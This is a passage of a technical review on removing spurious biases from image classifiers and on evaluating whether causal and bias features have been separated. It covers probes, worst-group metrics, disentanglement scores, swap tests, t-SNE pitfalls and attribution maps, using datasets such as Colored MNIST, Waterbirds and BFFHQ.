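Each perfect pair can rule out one spurious direction, so 20 suitable pairs are enough to rule out 20 directions.

Imperfect pairs also differ slightly in causal features. If the classifier had to ignore every difference, enough pairs would force it to ignore useful information. Bai and colleagues therefore find the r directions in which the pairs differ most, remove them from all the inputs, and train an ordinary classifier on what remains. Some of the bias remains if r is too small, and causal information is lost too if r is too large.

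For logistic regression, they prove that

test loss ≤ training loss + ‖θ‖ · [2√λ₁ · ‖ε‖ / (σ_s − σ_{s+1}) + √λ_{s+1}].

Here ε is the error in the pair differences, and σ₁, σ₂, … measure how much perfect pairs would differ in each direction, from most to least. The λ values measure how far the test data shift along the spurious directions, and s is the smaller of r and the number of spurious directions. The theorem assumes that perfect pairs would cover all the spurious directions and that ‖ε‖ is at most about 0.29 times the gap σ_s − σ_{s+1}.

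If r is at least the number of spurious directions, the last term vanishes. At the largest permitted error, the term in brackets is about 0.59√λ₁, compared with √λ₁ in their bound for standard training. However, the training loss may be higher because the classifier has fewer features to use, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

The bound covers a generator's consistent mistakes only if they are small. Suppose the first coordinate is shape and the second is colour, and a perfect edit changes an image by (0, 2). A generator that always changes shape as well might instead change it by (2t, 2). The method would then remove the direction (t, 1) rather than colour alone, and more pairs from the same generator would not correct this. The theorem's condition limits t to about 0.29 in this example. At that limit, a classifier that gives shape a weight of 1 would still give colour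 a weight of −0.29.

On artificial data with 100 dimensions, of which 20 were spurious, 20 perfect pairs were enough to match the accuracy of a classifier trained on the test distribution. Small errors in the pairs made little difference, but larger ones lowered accuracy. Bai and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on CLIP's representations. On a noisy version of Colored MNIST where the best possible accuracy is 75%, 256 pairs raised test accuracy from 9.3% to 69.3%.

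On Waterbirds, only 240 imperfect pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%. But the quality of the pairs was crucial. Pairing each image with its nearest neighbour lowered worst-group accuracy to 52.1%, and pairing images at random lowered it to 26.9%.

These experiments do not settle the objection about biased generators. Bai and colleagues made the Waterbirds pairs by pasting the same cut-out birds onto new backgrounds, so no generator could have altered the birds. They also propose collecting pairs without editing, for example by photographing one specimen through two microscopes or X-raying one patient on two machines. Such pairs can reveal a bias from the equipment even if nobody knows which visual feature carries it.

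## How can one measure whether the separation succeeded?

A network that splits its representation into z_c and z_b can fail in three ways. The classifier may still rely on the bias, either vector may contain information that belongs in the other, or the classifier may use z_b when it should use z_c. These failures can occur separately, so one test cannot detect them all. Most papers report accuracy on images where the bias no longer helps, which can detect reliance on the bias but reveals little about what each vector contains.

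### Does the classifier resist the bias?

Average accuracy on biased data can hide complete failure on rare cases. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which 98% of the images show cows on grass. A model that answers "cow" whenever an image contains grass can reach 98% accuracy and still miss every cow on a road.

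Researchers therefore measure accuracy on an unbiased test set, on conflicting samples alone, or on the worst combination of label and bias value.

An unbiased test set still contains some aligned samples. If there are K equally common labels, each with its own usual bias value, then

unbiased accuracy = (1/K) · aligned accuracy + (1 − 1/K) · conflicting accuracy.

A network that uses only the bias therefore scores 10% on Colored MNIST but 50% on a task with two classes, such as BFFHQ.

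*Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, a benchmark paper that shares some authors with the feature-swapping work, shows how much the choice of test set matters. The table gives its results on BFFHQ when 0.5% of the training faces conflict with the bias. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half of the unbiased test set is aligned.

| Method | Unbiased test set | Conflicting faces | Aligned faces (calculated) |
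|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.46% | 48.78% | 98.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 73.07% | 52.52% | 93.6% |
| Swapping | 71.72% | 46.78% | 96.7% |

The standard network got fewer than half of the conflicting faces right, despite a respectable score of 73%. It scored higher than Learning from Failure on the unbiased set but almost 4 points lower on the conflicting faces.

Conflicting accuracy can mislead too. A classifier that called every woman old and every man young would score 100% on the conflicting faces of BFFHQ, although it used only gender. Worst-group accuracy would expose it, because it would get every aligned face wrong. So would the Align-Conflict score from the same benchmark, which is the harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy:

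AC = 2 · A_aligned · A_conflicting / (A_aligned + A_conflicting).

The score is zero if either accuracy is zero. For the standard network in the table it would be about 65%.

High scores on all these measures don't prove separation, because z_c may contain colour information that the classifier ignores. That leak would be harmless until somebody trained a new classifier on z_c with biased data, which could teach it to use the colour.

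### How tuning leaks information about the bias

Every method has settings, such as the weight of the swap loss and when to stop training. Developers usually choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on validation data. If those data have the same bias as the training set, choosing by average accuracy favours models that rely on that bias.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found a second problem when they tracked a standard network as it trained on Waterbirds. For a while, accuracy kept rising on conflicting validation images while it fell on aligned ones. Average accuracy fell too, because most images are aligned. A developer who stopped training at the first drop would have missed the later improvement on conflicting images.

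The "price of unawareness" measures how much worst-group accuracy is lost by choosing the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. It is the best worst-group test accuracy among all the settings tried, divided by the worst-group test accuracy of the chosen setting. If the best setting reached 80% and the chosen one reached 60%, the price would be 1.33. When Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and a third method were tuned on Waterbirds using average validation accuracy, the chosen models did no better on the worst group than comparable standard networks, and some did worse.

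The usual solution is to tune on validation data with bias labels or with extra conflicting samples. The model is then selected using information that a developer with only biased data would lack, even if the training algorithm never receives a bias label. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* found that the papers on ReBias, Learning from Failure and feature swapping did not specify how they chose their settings, and that EnD used a balanced validation set. In language research, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) acknowledged in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* that they tuned one of their methods on the test set because they had no suitable validation data.

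The AC score works on an ordinary biased validation set, but somebody still has to label which validation samples conflict. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) avoids those labels by using the predictions of a deliberately biased network. It groups validation samples by their true label y and the biased network's answer ŷ_b, then averages accuracy over the groups:

(1/K²) · Σ accuracy on samples with label y and biased answer ŷ_b.

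In Colored MNIST, the sevens that the biased network misclassifies as zeros are probably red. This small group gets the same weight as the large group of ordinary sevens. This grouping works only if the biased network's errors reveal the bias, so it is not an independent check on a method that already relies on that assumption.

### Does each vector contain only its own information?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen representation to test what can be predicted from it. Testing the separation takes four probes, one for each pairing of a vector with a label. The table gives invented results for Colored MNIST. The probes are trained and tested on unbiased data, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

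| Vector | Probe for digit | Probe for colour |
|---|---|---|
| z_c | 90% | 40% |
| z_b | 12% | 98% |

In this example, z_b holds the colour and almost nothing about the digit. The vector z_c describes the digit well but also holds some information about the colour. A probe would score 40% if it read the colour correctly in a third of the images and guessed in the rest. After a perfect split, the scores for z_c on colour and z_b on digit would both be near 10%.

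The same table would be useless on biased data. If z_c contains only shape and 1% of the images are conflicting, a probe can still predict colour with 99% accuracy from the digit's shape, for example by predicting "red" for every zero. It would score almost the same on a z_c that also contains colour. Training the probe on biased data and testing it on unbiased data doesn't solve this, because the probe may learn to infer colour from shape and miss a weaker colour signal in z_c.

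If no unbiased data exist, one can train the probe on images of a single digit. All sevens have the same label, so a probe that predicts their colour from z_c is using information other than the digit's identity. But the 1% version of Colored MNIST has only five or six sevens in each unusual colour, so the result would be noisy.

Even on good data, a low score shows only that this type of probe could not detect the information. For example, a linear probe can miss a colour that z_c encodes nonlinearly. A high score does not show that the network's own classifier uses the information.

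### Why probes use correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They prove that a probe for one concept can rely on features of another, even when the first concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Their lemma starts from conditions that should favour a clean probe, one that uses only the concept features. The representation is already separated into task features z_m and concept features z_p, and a linear probe can classify every example correctly from z_p alone. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest examples. If the task features also separate the two concept labels among the examples nearest to a clean probe's boundary, the probe with the largest margin gives some weight to the task features.

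Four invented examples show why. Each has one coordinate for shape and one for colour, and the probe has to tell red from blue.

| True colour | Shape coordinate | Colour coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Red | −1 | 3 |
| Blue | −1 | −1 |
| Blue | 1 | −3 |

A probe that uses only the colour coordinate classifies all four examples correctly, and the nearest examples lie at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies all four correctly, but every example lies at a distance of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Maximising the margin therefore yields the probe that mixes shape and colour. This happens even though shape and colour are unrelated across the four examples, because they agree in the two examples nearest the colour-only probe's boundary. Balanced data thus reduce the problem but do not rule it out.

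The proof assumes a frozen representation and a maximum-margin probe, although probes trained long enough with the usual logistic loss approach the same solution on separable data. Kumar and colleagues tested the proof's consequences without these assumptions on a synthetic text task and three real ones. The real tasks were MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, and two tasks on tweets, with the author's gender as the concept in one and race in the other.

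They first trained classifiers that did not use the concept, then applied null-space projection repeatedly, with a new probe each time. A sound removal method should have left these classifiers unchanged, but accuracy on the synthetic task eventually fell to chance (50%) at every strength of correlation. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance whenever the task and concept labels were correlated. Stopping early could also leave a classifier worse than before projection. In one synthetic case, where the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier had become more dependent on the concept by the time its accuracy began to drop.

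Amnesic probing, a popular test, removes a concept and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the classifier had used it. Here accuracy dropped even though the classifiers had not used the concept, which undermines the test.

Kumar and colleagues also examined adversarial training, in which the network learns to make a probe fail. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling near the level that the correlation alone would produce. If task and concept labels agree in 90% of examples, a probe can score about 90% whether the representation contains only task features or also keeps some of the concept, so the score does not show whether the concept was fully removed.

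They recommend measuring the classifier's behaviour with a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − A_conflicting / A*_conflicting|,

where A*_conflicting is the conflicting accuracy of a clean classifier. If the model scores 60% and the clean classifier 80%, ψ is 0.25. On the synthetic task, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with a direct test that edited the concept in the text.

The weak point of ψ is the clean classifier, which Kumar and colleagues train only on examples with one value of the concept. On the 1% version of Colored MNIST, these could be the red images, which include about 5,450 zeros but only about 49 images of all other digits combined. The reference accuracy would then be poor, so ψ would make a biased model look better than it is. The score also measures only the classifier being tested, so it cannot show what z_c contains.

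### Comparing predictions within each label

A biased test set can still show whether a classifier uses the bias, if it includes bias labels and some samples whose bias conflicts with their class label. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) compares predictions for samples that share a class label.

Let R be the probability that the classifier gives to one class, Y the true label and C the colour. On biased data, R and C are correlated even if the classifier sees only shape, but not once the label is fixed. The test is therefore whether

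R ⊥ C | Y,

which means that R and C are independent among samples with the same label. Suppose a classifier gives red sevens an average probability of 0.70 of being sevens and blue sevens 0.95. That gap within a single label would suggest that colour affects the predictions.

Chaibub Neto tested this on a two-class Colored MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. In training, 98% of the images in each class had that class's usual colour. Across six test sets, that share ranged from 98% down to 10%. A convolutional network supplied 16 features, and a linear regression estimated how much of each feature came from colour so that this part could be subtracted. Over 100 repetitions, logistic regression on the original features lost accuracy as that share fell, and its predictions depended on colour even among images with the same label. On the adjusted features, accuracy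 fell much less, and the partial correlation between prediction and colour, given the label, was close to zero.

A random forest, which can combine features nonlinearly, failed the test on the same adjusted features, losing accuracy under strong shifts. The features still contained colour information in a form the linear classifier could not use. Passing the test with one classifier therefore does not show that the representation is free of colour information.

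Partial correlation also detects only linear dependence. And if the label is coarse, a classifier can fail the test without using the spurious feature. In BFFHQ, "young" covers ages 10 to 29. If the young women in a test set were mostly teenagers and the young men mostly in their late twenties, a classifier that used only age could be more confident that the women were young.

### Why general disentanglement scores fit poorly

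Research on the older kind of disentanglement, which assigns one coordinate to each factor, has produced many scores. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared several of them on more than 14,000 models and found that they don't always agree. Two of the most common scores are MIG and DCI.

The mutual information gap (MIG) asks whether one coordinate knows much more about a factor than any other coordinate does. For each factor, it takes the two coordinates with the highest mutual information and computes

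MIG = (I₁ − I₂) / H,

where I₁ and I₂ are those two values and H is the factor's entropy, the total information needed to specify it. The final score averages this over the factors.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Computing it involves training a model to predict each factor from all the coordinates and recording how important each coordinate was. A coordinate that matters for only one factor gets a disentanglement score of 1, and one that matters equally for all factors gets 0. With two factors, a coordinate with 90% of its importance on digit and 10% on colour would get about 0.53. The overall disentanglement score weights coordinates by their importance. Completeness measures whether each factor depends on a single coordinate, and informativeness measures the prediction error.

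MIG and DCI both examine single coordinates, whereas the split into z_c and z_b concerns two groups of coordinates. If z_c spreads the digit evenly over 16 coordinates, the two most informative ones carry about the same amount of information about it, so MIG is near zero even when the split is clean. DCI completeness is low for the same reason. DCI disentanglement is less affected, but it penalises a coordinate that mixes slant with thickness if those count as separate factors, even though such mixing inside z_c is harmless.

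*Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023) points out that MIG gives low scores to properly disentangled representations when factors are correlated. Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images is an extreme case. A representation with one coordinate for the digit and another for the colour would be perfectly disentangled. The digit coordinate would capture all 2.30 nats of the digit's entropy, but the colour coordinate would capture 2.22 of them, because colour nearly determines the digit. MIG for the digit would then be (2.30 − 2.22)/2.30, or about 0.03, compared with 1 for the same representation on unbiased data.

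*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) isolated such effects by building representations directly from known factors, so that any change in a score came from the score itself. DCI gave near-zero values to representations that had mixed the factors but lost no information. Yet for another mixed representation, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per factor grew from 1.5 to 10. A third score, which matches each factor to the coordinate that correlates with it best, gave 0.83 to pure noise when there were half as many coordinates as samples. R², the share of a factor's variance that a probe can explain, was the most robust measure in the main tests. The two-by-two table measures something close to this, so the specialised scores add little here.

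Computing the scores on uncorrelated data removes part of the distortion. For this reason, *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) trains on correlated data but evaluates on the full, uncorrelated dataset. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) instead adapts a score to correlated factors, but this requires the true causal model behind the data, which is available only for synthetic datasets.

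### Does the classifier ignore the bias vector?

The final classifier receives both vectors, so even a perfect split doesn't show which one it uses. Lee and colleagues tested this by swapping bias vectors between images after training and measuring what they call swapping accuracy. The causal classifier should still predict the label of the image that supplied z_c, and the bias classifier should predict the bias of the image that supplied z_b.

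| Dataset | Classifier and target | Original vectors | Swapped vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Causal, digit | 76.08% | 71.40% |
| Colored MNIST | Bias, colour | 98.07% | 94.29% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Causal, object | 35.63% | 35.14% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Bias, corruption | 74.16% | 76.46% |
| BFFHQ | Causal, age | 57.40% | 58.40% |
| BFFHQ | Bias, gender | 49.00% | 51.60% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model separates the two vectors well, because accuracy changed little. The table doesn't support this for BFFHQ. Gender has two values there, so the bias classifier's 49.00% and 51.60% are about what guessing would give. The classifier had not learned to recognise gender, and z_b may not have contained it in a usable form. If z_b contains nothing useful, shuffling it changes little, however badly the model has separated the features. The causal classifier's 57.40%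 is also not far above chance.

The results for Colored MNIST are better, since the bias classifier clearly recognises colour. But stable accuracy is weak evidence even there, because a causal classifier that relied entirely on the bias vector could show it too. If the classifier ignored z_c and predicted the digit that usually has the colour in z_b, it would score 10% on an unbiased test set. It would score 10% again after the swap, because colour and digit would still be unrelated.

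By the same reasoning, however, the 4.7-point drop on Colored MNIST suggests that the vectors share information. If z_c held only shape and z_b only colour, the swap would leave the expected accuracy on unbiased images unchanged. Either z_b contains some of the shape and the classifier had been using it, or z_c contains some colour and the mismatch with the new z_b causes errors. Lee and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, but the drop is too large to be sampling noise if they used all 10,000 MNIST test images.

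Counting all changed predictions, whether or not they were correct, makes the test more sensitive. The imaginary colour-reading classifier would change its answer in about 90% of swaps. So does running the swap on biased images, where that classifier's accuracy would fall from 99% to 10%. Neither method can detect colour information in z_c, because swapping z_b leaves z_c unchanged.

### Editing the input

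One can check for copies of the bias anywhere in the network by changing the bias in the input and running the whole model again. For Colored MNIST, a program can repaint a red seven in blue. If the prediction changes, the classifier uses colour, whichever vector carried it. Even if the prediction stays the same, a change in z_c shows that z_c contains colour. The size of that change has to be compared with a baseline, such as the usual distance between the z_c vectors of two different sevens of the same colour.

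The Interventional Robustness Score, which Locatello and colleagues include in their comparison, measures the largest shift in the representation when one factor is held fixed and another is changed. It suits the two-vector split better than MIG does, because the shift can be measured for z_c as a whole.

Editing text avoids the problem of image generators that change several features at once, but the edit has to preserve the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text classifiers:

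1. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes each as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A screening step keeps those that seem to raise the classifier's rate of predicting that label even where the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears and the meaning stays. The program checks that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
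5. The method compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after each edit.

The classifier counts as using a pattern if removing the pattern lowers that probability on average by more than a set threshold and the drop is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two pre-2020 language models, after training them on MultiNLI. Of ten patterns associated with the labels, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. One pattern was strongly associated with the labels in the data, with an odds ratio of 10, but neither model used it. So a correlation in the training data doesn't establish that a model has learned it.

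As one would expect, the test also found no shortcuts among the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test on two sentiment datasets. In film reviews and similar texts, words of praise accompany positive labels because they express the sentiment being classified.

In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. If the other six changed the true answer, even a flawless classifier should change its prediction on them. That could lower the average probability by up to 6 points, twice the 3-point threshold on MultiNLI. The method also removes overlapping patterns together, so it can overstate the effect of each. It finds only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes biases of topic or style. *UNMASK* tests ordinary classifiers, but one could use the same pairs of texts to test whether z_c changes in a two-branch model.

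### A protocol that combines the tests

The tests work best in an order that settles simple problems before subtle ones:

1. Fix the tuning rule in advance, give every method the same validation data, and state whether those data contain bias labels or extra conflicting samples.
2. Report accuracy for each combination of label and bias value over several runs, beside a standard network and, where possible, one trained on unbiased data.
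3. Check whether predictions depend on the bias among samples with the same label.
4. Train the four probes on unbiased data, in linear and nonlinear versions, and repeat them with random vectors as a control.
5. Confirm that z_b predicts the bias, then swap the bias vectors and count the changed predictions.
6. Edit the bias in the input and measure the change in both z_c and the prediction.

Steps 2 to 6 require people to know what the bias is and to label or edit it in some test data, even if the training method does not need that knowledge. The protocol therefore cannot rule out a bias nobody has thought of. For a known bias, the results together help locate the fault.

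| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Swapping z_b changes many predictions | The classifier reads the bias vector |
| Swapping changes few predictions, but editing the input changes many | The classifier uses a copy of the bias in z_c |
| Neither changes many predictions, but a probe finds the bias in z_c | The bias has leaked, and a new classifier might use it |
| Swapping changes few predictions, and z_b does not predict the bias | The swap says nothing about separation |
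| Swaps, edits and probes find no leak, but conflicting accuracy is low | The split may be clean, but z_c describes the causal features poorly |

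## What can visualisations show about the separation?

Papers on disentanglement often support their accuracy figures with pictures. Lee and colleagues show plots in which z_c and z_b form clusters, and images that a decoder reconstructed from swapped vectors. Fan and colleagues show similar plots and drawings of the edges their mask selected. Such pictures can show that a vector contains some information, but they are much weaker evidence that z_c contains no information about colour and z_b none about shape.

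### How t-SNE draws a plot

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) draws high-dimensional vectors as points in the plane and keeps neighbours together as far as possible. For each vector x_i, it computes how likely every other vector x_j is to be a neighbour:

P(j|i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²),

where the sum runs over all vectors except x_i. The user chooses roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm sets each σ_i to match. It then averages P(j|i) and P(i|j) for every pair. Distances in the plane give a second set of values, with 1/(1 + distance²) in place of the exponential, and the algorithm moves the points until the two sets agree as closely as it can make them.

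In the Colored MNIST plots by Lee and colleagues, z_c clusters by digit and z_b by colour. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern on CMNIST-75sp. They add that the background colours are mixed in the plot of z_c and the digits are mixed in the plot of z_b. Each group concludes that its method separated the features.

The algorithm never receives the labels, which people use only to colour the finished plot. Clusters that match the digits are therefore evidence that z_c contains information about the digit. The plot doesn't show how strong the clusters are or what else z_c contains.

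### A perfect plot from weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They measure the strength of a cluster with the silhouette score, among other measures. For one point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Then

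S = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means tight clusters that lie far apart, and a score near 0 means almost no separation. For every average score between 0 and 1, Bergam and colleagues construct a dataset of two equal-sized clusters with that score. All of these datasets share a t-SNE plot that scores exactly 1.

The reason is that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged:

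exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The extra factor appears in the numerator of P(j|i) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

Suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 if they are in the same cluster and 4 if they are in different clusters. The distances are then 1 and 2, so the silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.20. The score falls to about 0.01, but the t-SNE plot stays the same. One way to add the 100 is to give each point its own extra coordinate, which is √50 for that point and zero for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of these coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Random noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect.

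Bergam and colleagues also did this with real measurements of 2,638 cells. The altered dataset had much weaker clusters, but its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original. Conversely, they produced strikingly different plots from 200 points that were all equally far from each other by changing the squared distances by about 1%.

These results limit what a plot of z_c can show, but the plot is still useful. Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so if a zero's nearest neighbours were other zeros, they still are. The most extreme cases also require many dimensions. In the Colored MNIST model of Lee and colleagues, z_c has only 16 coordinates, too few for thousands of points to be almost equally far apart. Their model for faces uses 512, so the problem could be worse there. In both models, the width of the gaps in the plot doesn't measure how well the vectors separate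 the classes.

### Colour that a plot can miss

A more serious risk is that z_c encodes colour and the plot doesn't show it. Suppose 15 of z_c's 16 coordinates describe shape, and each has variance 1 among images of the same digit. The last coordinate is 0.1 for red images and −0.1 for blue ones. Two images of the same digit then have an average squared distance of 30 if their colours match and 30.04 if they don't. A plot that depends on distances won't reveal such a small difference, but a classifier can tell red from blue without error by checking the sign of the last coordinate.

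Trained networks represent some features this weakly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It reported both perfectly on new data, but in the layer before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for only about 5%. A plot of the directions with the most variance, found by principal component analysis (PCA), showed clear clusters for the simple feature and no visible pattern for the complicated one.

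Colour is usually the simpler feature, so this problem may affect plots of z_b more than plots of z_c. Neat colour clusters in z_b could hide much information about shape. Colour in z_c would be hard to see if training had weakened it without removing it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, warns that sparse autoencoders may neglect the same features, because their training favours reconstructing high-variance ones.

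t-SNE can also lose strong clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. Adding a single point at the mean of the data destroyed them, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. PCA still showed both groups. In a collection of 2,225 news articles on five topics, adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. UMAP, a popular alternative, was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably.

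t-SNE can also fail to separate rare samples. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in. Bias-conflicting images are about as rare in the 1% version of Colored MNIST, so a t-SNE plot might draw the few red sevens among the other sevens even if leaked colour gave them unusual positions in z_c.

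As with probes, the images should be unbiased or show a single digit, since biased data would make even a perfect z_c appear to cluster by colour. Even if no grouping by colour appears, a probe is a stronger test because it is trained to find directions that predict colour, including those with little variance.

### What does a decoder add?

Lee and colleagues also froze the trained model and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct each image from z_c and z_b. They then swapped the bias vectors between images. The reconstructed digits kept their shapes but took on the colours of the images that supplied z_b. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two vectors contain colour and digit information independently.

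But the swap only shows which vector the decoder takes the colour from. Suppose z_b records the colour exactly and z_c contains a noisy copy. The decoder makes the smallest error by taking the colour from z_b and ignoring the copy. After a swap, its output has the new colour, just as it would if z_c contained no colour.

A decoder can also supply details that neither vector contains. Lee and colleagues trained the digit decoder to minimise the squared difference from the original image. If the vectors don't specify a digit's slant, the best output under this loss is an average over the likely slants, which looks like an ordinary digit with blurred edges. On biased data, the decoder can also infer one feature from the other. For example, if z_c describes a digit poorly, red in z_b suggests that the digit is a zero.

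The problem is greater for faces because Lee and colleagues also trained the decoder against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. This training rewards the decoder for producing realistic wrinkles or hair, whether or not the vectors specify them. In the printed examples, gender changes with z_b and age with z_c, and red boxes mark the faces with the most obvious age differences. But in the swap test on the same dataset, the bias classifier predicted gender no better than chance, and a few chosen faces aren't enough to show whether z_b contains gender information.

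Training a decoder on z_c alone, using unbiased images, would be more informative. If it reproduced the right colours, z_c would have to contain colour. If it gave every digit the same average colour, the decoder could not recover usable colour information from z_c. Such a decoder is a probe that outputs an image, and it has the usual limits of a probe.

### What an edge-mask picture leaves out

Fan and colleagues draw the causal and bias subgraphs of several digits, with thicker lines for higher-weight edges. In the causal subgraphs, the thickest edges trace the digit. The outline remains visible when the background colour was not in the training set, so the mask has learned something about where digits are.

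The drawings cannot show that the causal branch excludes colour, because the mask never removes node features. If 50 of a graph's 75 patches belong to the background and the network averages the node vectors, two thirds of that average comes from background patches, however low their edge weights are. A model that relies on the background colours could therefore have the same mask as one that ignores them.

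A clean outline may also mean only that the mask network has learned to recognise the colour of the strokes. The drawing of the bias subgraph does not independently confirm the separation, because it is the negative of the causal subgraph's drawing.

A bad visualisation is more informative than a good one, because if the thickest causal edges lay in the background, the mask would clearly have failed to find the digit.

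### Testing attribution maps with a planted signal

The simplest attribution map shows the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by letting only positive signals pass back through the network.

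*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether post hoc explanations help someone who doesn't know what the bias is. The paper's example is an engineer who has to check a knee arthritis model without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. In the biased training sets, they added one of three signals to the images of a single class: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they computed a spurious score:

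score = P(model predicts class j with the signal | it did not predict j without it),

where j is the class that had the signal in training. If 1,000 images are not classified as j, and adding the tag changes the prediction to j for 900 of them, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and signal.

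They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 high similarity. They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the spurious model's map of an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value means that the method finds a signal people already suspect.
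- **Cause for concern:** the spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the signal. A high value means that the maps give little warning.
- **False alarm:** the two models' maps of an image with the signal. A high value means that a normal model may look as if it relies on the signal.

The table gives the results for bone age.

| Method | Known, tag | Known, blur | Concern, tag | Concern, blur | False alarm, tag | False alarm, blur |
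|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The maps located the tag fairly well but not the blur. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag. The maps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal tag map in normal models (0.76) than in models that relied on the tag (0.71).

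Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning when the signal is unknown. The concern scores alone only weakly support this, because values around 0.37 on the paper's scale mean that the two models' maps looked quite different. But an engineer checking a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and would have to recognise that its maps were odd.

They tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV uses example images of a concept, such as hospital tags, to find the concept's direction inside the network, and then measures how strongly that direction affects a class score. When the researchers tested for the spurious signals directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, spurious and normal models gave similar results. Influence functions rank training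 images by how much they affect a prediction. They ranked tagged training images highly only when the test image was also tagged.

Attribution maps have a more basic limitation on Colored MNIST, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels. If a map highlights a red seven, the model could be using the digit's shape or its colour.

### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations of dog-breed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some learned in advance that the model might rely on spurious signals. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

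| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, all three explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral. Influence functions lowered the normal model's rating just as much.

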